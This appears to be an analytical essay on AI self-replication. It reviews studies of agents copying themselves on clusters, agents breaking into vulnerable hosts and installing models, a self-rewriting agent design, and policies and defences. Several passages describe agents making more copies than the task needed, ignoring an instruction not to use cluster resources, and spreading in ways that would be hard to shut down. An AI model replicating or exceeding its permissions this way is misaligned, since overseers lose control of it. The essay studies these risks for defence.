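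SOCK's overall score is hard to interpret because it combines success with speed, detectability and use of resources. The number of tasks passed is a better guide to what the models could do. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored 7.58.

### Ability and inclination

Asking an agent to copy itself tests whether it can, but not whether it would do so without being asked. The experiment in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) therefore did not mention copying to the agents. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers under shared management software. It had a manual for operating the cluster and had to keep the service working properly as requests piled up. The researchers gave about 20 models ten trials each and recorded whether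 the agent started at least one more instance of itself.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the success rate rose with size, from 0% for the 7B model to 40% for the 32B model and 100% for the 72B model. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten trials, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the smallest and largest models. Large size did not guarantee success, since Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 70% of trials but the newer Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in none.

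The agents did not meet Shanghai AI Lab's own definition of self-replication, which requires copying the weights, code and running environment to other machines without human supervision. In the successful run the lab describes in detail, the agent only told the management software to run more instances, and that software did the copying and building. For models that run on a company's computers, such as Claude, the new instance contained no weights. The lab acknowledges that this makes the comparison with open models uneven. Adding instances was also the expected way to do the job, since full success required at least three.

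Zhang and Yu's team, from the same lab, used these trials to measure agents' inclination to copy themselves by counting how often they made more copies than the job needed. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but only Qwen made too many, and it did so every time. The team then ran another test in which the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it.

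| Model | Heavy load: copied | Heavy load: too many | Heavy load, told not to use the cluster's resources: copied | Shutdowns: copied | Shutdowns: too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | not reported | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, without thinking | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
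| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 30% |

The models that were most restrained under heavy load were among the least restrained when instances were disappearing, while Qwen 2.5 72B changed in the opposite direction. A single score for a model's tendency to copy itself would therefore be misleading.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions do not match their data. They write that the Claude models stopped copying when told not to use the cluster's resources, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. They also find it worrying that o4-mini copied itself more often when the instructions added that failure would lead to its shutdown, but the increase was only from two trials in ten to three, which could easily be chance.

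They also conclude that models copy less recklessly when they write out their reasoning first, in "thinking" mode. The heavy-load results point that way. But in the shutdown test, Qwen3 32B made too many copies in 70% of trials with thinking and 40% without. The published risk scores suggest the reverse, at 0.70 with thinking and 0.85 without. The study's formula is

risk = (share of trials with a copy) × (½ × share with too many copies + ½ × a measure of total copies)

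The measure of total copies cannot exceed 1, so the score without thinking can be at most 1 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.70. The two published scores therefore appear to be swapped.

In both tests, copying helped with the job people had assigned. A clearer test of whether an agent is inclined to copy itself would give it the means to do so and a job for which copies are useless.

### What models could do in 2026

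By 2026, much better models were doing harder versions of these tasks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required agents to break into another computer on a test network with deliberate weaknesses. A successful agent then installed a working model on that computer, along with a copy of its own program and instructions.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, up from 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5 in the previous generation. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen's weights rather than their own. In von Neumann's terms, each was a constructor working from another machine's description, so the offspring was a different and weaker model.

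Qwen agents could install copies of themselves. Qwen3.6 27B, which ran on a single specialised chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 6 to 19%. Air and colleagues report that a successful copy could attack another target and copy itself again. Open models can therefore complete the whole cycle of attacking and copying when suitable, poorly protected hosts are available.

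Anthropic studied much cheaper hosts in an October 2026 paper. Its researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 altogether (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, an agent would need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens and three days to write 100,000.

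A separate experiment tested whether a model could spread through eight simulated Android devices that were cut off from the outside world. The open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left out a security check that normally protects such devices, so they regarded the result as an upper limit. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that stronger models also completed the process, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it.

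The 26B model on the television boxes is in the size range that struggled. Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but thought small models might be only months away from spreading across household devices on their own (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). This forecast depends on small models continuing to improve, which they have done quickly so far. The smallest still make basic mistakes. When Saxton put a 1B model on the cheap computer that controls his lights, it tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist.

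### Copying once and continuing to spread

Whether copies spread depends on how many lasting new copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it. If each copy makes *m* attempts and succeeds with probability *p*, that number is

R = *m* × *p*

The population can grow only if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is above 1. Growth stops when suitable hosts run out. Qwen3.6 27B succeeds in 33% of attempts, so each copy must make more than three attempts on average before it is removed. The same is true of a line that starts with Opus 4.6 from the second generation on, because its copies run Qwen.

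On real networks, *p* would probably be lower, because the researchers chose vulnerable targets, but *m* might be much larger, because a program that nobody notices can keep trying for months. The published tests measure *p* under easy conditions and give little information about *m*. To survive unaided, an agent also needs a continuing supply of electricity and computing power, which it must either buy or take without the owner noticing.

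ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Someone would have to remove it from each device separately, and many owners never look at the software on their devices.

### A machine with a language model as its payload

An exact copy is no more capable than its parent, so capability can grow only if something changes the description. In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) builds an agent that can rewrite its own description, as von Neumann suggested a machine might, and uses a language model as the payload.

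Dalek's constructor, copier and controller are ordinary programs. A registry keeps the description up to date, and the payload consists of the language model and a program that tests the code it writes. The host supplies only a way to run programs, storage and a network. Reproduction works as follows:

1. The registry supplies the current description.
2. The copier packages it, without interpreting it, along with the basic software that every Dalek machine runs on.
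3. The controller starts this package as a new, empty machine.
4. The parent's constructor builds only the offspring's own constructor, copier and controller.
5. The controller sends the description and a start signal, after which the parent can no longer build inside the offspring.
6. The offspring builds the rest of itself.

In one experiment, Xie asked the machine to write "hello" into a file and read it back, although it had no tool for handling files. The language model wrote one. It failed two tests and passed the third, and the model then had the constructor install it. The whole job took about 90 seconds. A later offspring inherited an identical tool but not the file, because the tool was in the description and the file was only on the host. In an earlier attempt, the model had written a single-use program and never called it. Xie fixed this by changing the model's instructions.

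In another experiment, Xie removed the controller, so the machine could no longer reproduce. Xie then gave the model a specification of what a controller must do, but not the old code. The model wrote a 2,112-character replacement, and the machine reproduced again. Three generations carried the new controller, and the first two used it to reproduce. Von Neumann expected random changes to this part of the description to leave the offspring sterile. A model that writes code to a specification and tests it is much more likely to avoid this.

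Each experiment with a live model was run only once, so nobody knows how often these repairs would succeed. Xie also provided the tasks, specifications and diagnoses. In one case, a mistake in a command stopped machines from restarting a neighbour, and the model corrected it about 70 seconds after a person told it what was wrong. The experiment in which offspring inherited a change to the basic software did not use a language model, since Xie wrote that change himself.

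The copies do not inherit the language model's weights either. The description contains the address of a remote model, which was DeepSeek's in the first experiment. If the company closed the account, every generation would simultaneously lose the ability to write new parts. This resembles the broadcast design for molecular machines, except that Dalek's constructor, copier and controller do not need the model. Without the account, the machines would stop changing but could still copy themselves.

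Xie argues that the design makes supervision easier because every change to the machine goes through one type of request and is logged. The log does not cover files that a component reads or network connections it makes directly. The language model has no special permissions, but in the controller experiment it sent the constructor a request to install a component that could start and stop machines, and the constructor accepted it. Any safeguard against such requests would have to be in the constructor's code, which the model can also propose to replace.

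### A threshold for self-improvement

Von Neumann thought that machines above some minimum size could build others more complex than themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. They argue that the deciding factor is *introspection*, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation.

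Their construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which also explains self-printing programs:

1. Let *f* be a procedure that takes any program and simulates it for at most T steps. The limit ensures that the simulation always finishes.
2. Let V be a procedure that evaluates the result, and M one that rewrites the program in response.
3. Together, these procedures turn any program into another program. By the theorem, some program ω behaves exactly as if it had applied them to its own text.
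4. Running ω therefore produces the text of a successor. If the successor works in the same way, it produces another, and so on.

The theorem guarantees such a program for any V and M that always finish, even if V favors worse programs. It does not show that the successors get better, as Jiang Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that introspection is necessary for sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and they prove the narrower result that a self-contained program able to make any change to itself must contain a description of itself and something that can interpret it.

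They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can partly predict what they know, but they are unreliable at finding their own errors. The researchers found no evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. Attempts at self-improvement often stall after a few rounds. By this standard Dalek is incomplete, since it rewrites the program around the language model but not the model itself.

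One objection is that an AI system can build its successor and test it without first predicting how it will behave. Evolution produced more complex organisms in much the same way, without any organism simulating itself. The proposed threshold may apply to a sealed system that must work out every improvement internally, but AI companies have computers to run experiments, as well as outside tests and people to check the results.

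### How much of a successor AI builds now

AI already does much of the work of developing new AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

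Building a successor requires many such tasks. If ten had to succeed in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of finishing would be about 0.04%. People keep failures from stopping the work by checking results and reassigning tasks, so they still do a large part of the controller's job, even though the agents do much of the constructor's.

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 support the same conclusion. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor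 in recent gains, according to The News International, though he gave no measurement.

The 88% figure is a percentage of changes, not hours, so it can't be used to work out how much faster the work could go. Even if AI did its part instantly, the work could go at most twice as fast if the part people do took half of the original working time, or twenty times as fast if it took a twentieth.

These figures do not show whether self-improvement has a threshold. Jiang Zhang's team would expect improvement below a threshold to depend on people, but a gradual rise from 23% to 46% is also what one would expect if there were no threshold. Nobody has proposed a measurement that would show when a system had crossed one. The figures are more informative about Dalek. Xie's experiments show that a machine can install changes and pass them on, but people still have to choose the changes, and Google DeepMind's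 engineers still spend effort choosing such changes.

### Company rules and laws

AI companies were among the first to treat self-copying as a warning sign. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a threshold for autonomous replication. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a warning level for a model that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

The emphasis has since shifted towards AI that speeds up AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further testing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed autonomous replication as a subject for further study and made AI self-improvement one of three areas with formal risk levels. This shift makes sense for a company's own closed models, whose weights it can guard, but it does little about the open models in the 2026 experiments. One company's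 policy does not apply to another's models, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Shanghai AI Lab proposes a warning level for self-copying: a model that scores below 0.4 on the lab's safety scale would need stronger safeguards before release. Several Qwen models have already scored below that level. The lab's "red line" is unauthorised copying that causes widespread disruption, at which point it calls for suspending development or use. But half of the risk in this scoring depends on how often a model makes too many copies, and the shutdown test shows that this rate can change a lot with the task.

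The law mostly addresses self-copying as part of a wider loss of control. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists models that copy themselves or train other models among possible systemic risks. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Neither law bans building a system that can copy itself.

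### Where people can interrupt the cycle

Von Neumann's scheme suggests several ways to prevent an AI system from copying itself. One is to restrict access to the description. The weights are its largest part, and a closed model cannot copy itself if its agents cannot reach them. But an agent running on a closed model can still install an open one, as Opus 4.6 did.

Computing power is the scarce part of the constructor. A model with 122 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 122 gigabytes of memory. Most single chips have less than that, so large models run mainly in data centres, where operators can see unusual activity and stop it. Small models weaken this control because they can run on equipment that nobody supervises. For household devices, the most useful protection may be the ordinary security that Anthropic's researchers partly removed for their test.

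Agents that rent computers or use a remote model need accounts. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and stop service when payments or activity look suspicious, and a model's provider can close an account that many copies share. These measures do not affect copies that run their own weights on stolen computing power.

Defenders can stop the copies from spreading without blocking every attempt to replicate. Suppose that each copy makes five attempts a day, succeeds in 10% of them and lasts four days before someone removes it. Then R is 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 2, and the population doubles with each generation. If defenders remove each copy after one day, R falls to 0.5 and the population shrinks, even though 10% of attempts still succeed.
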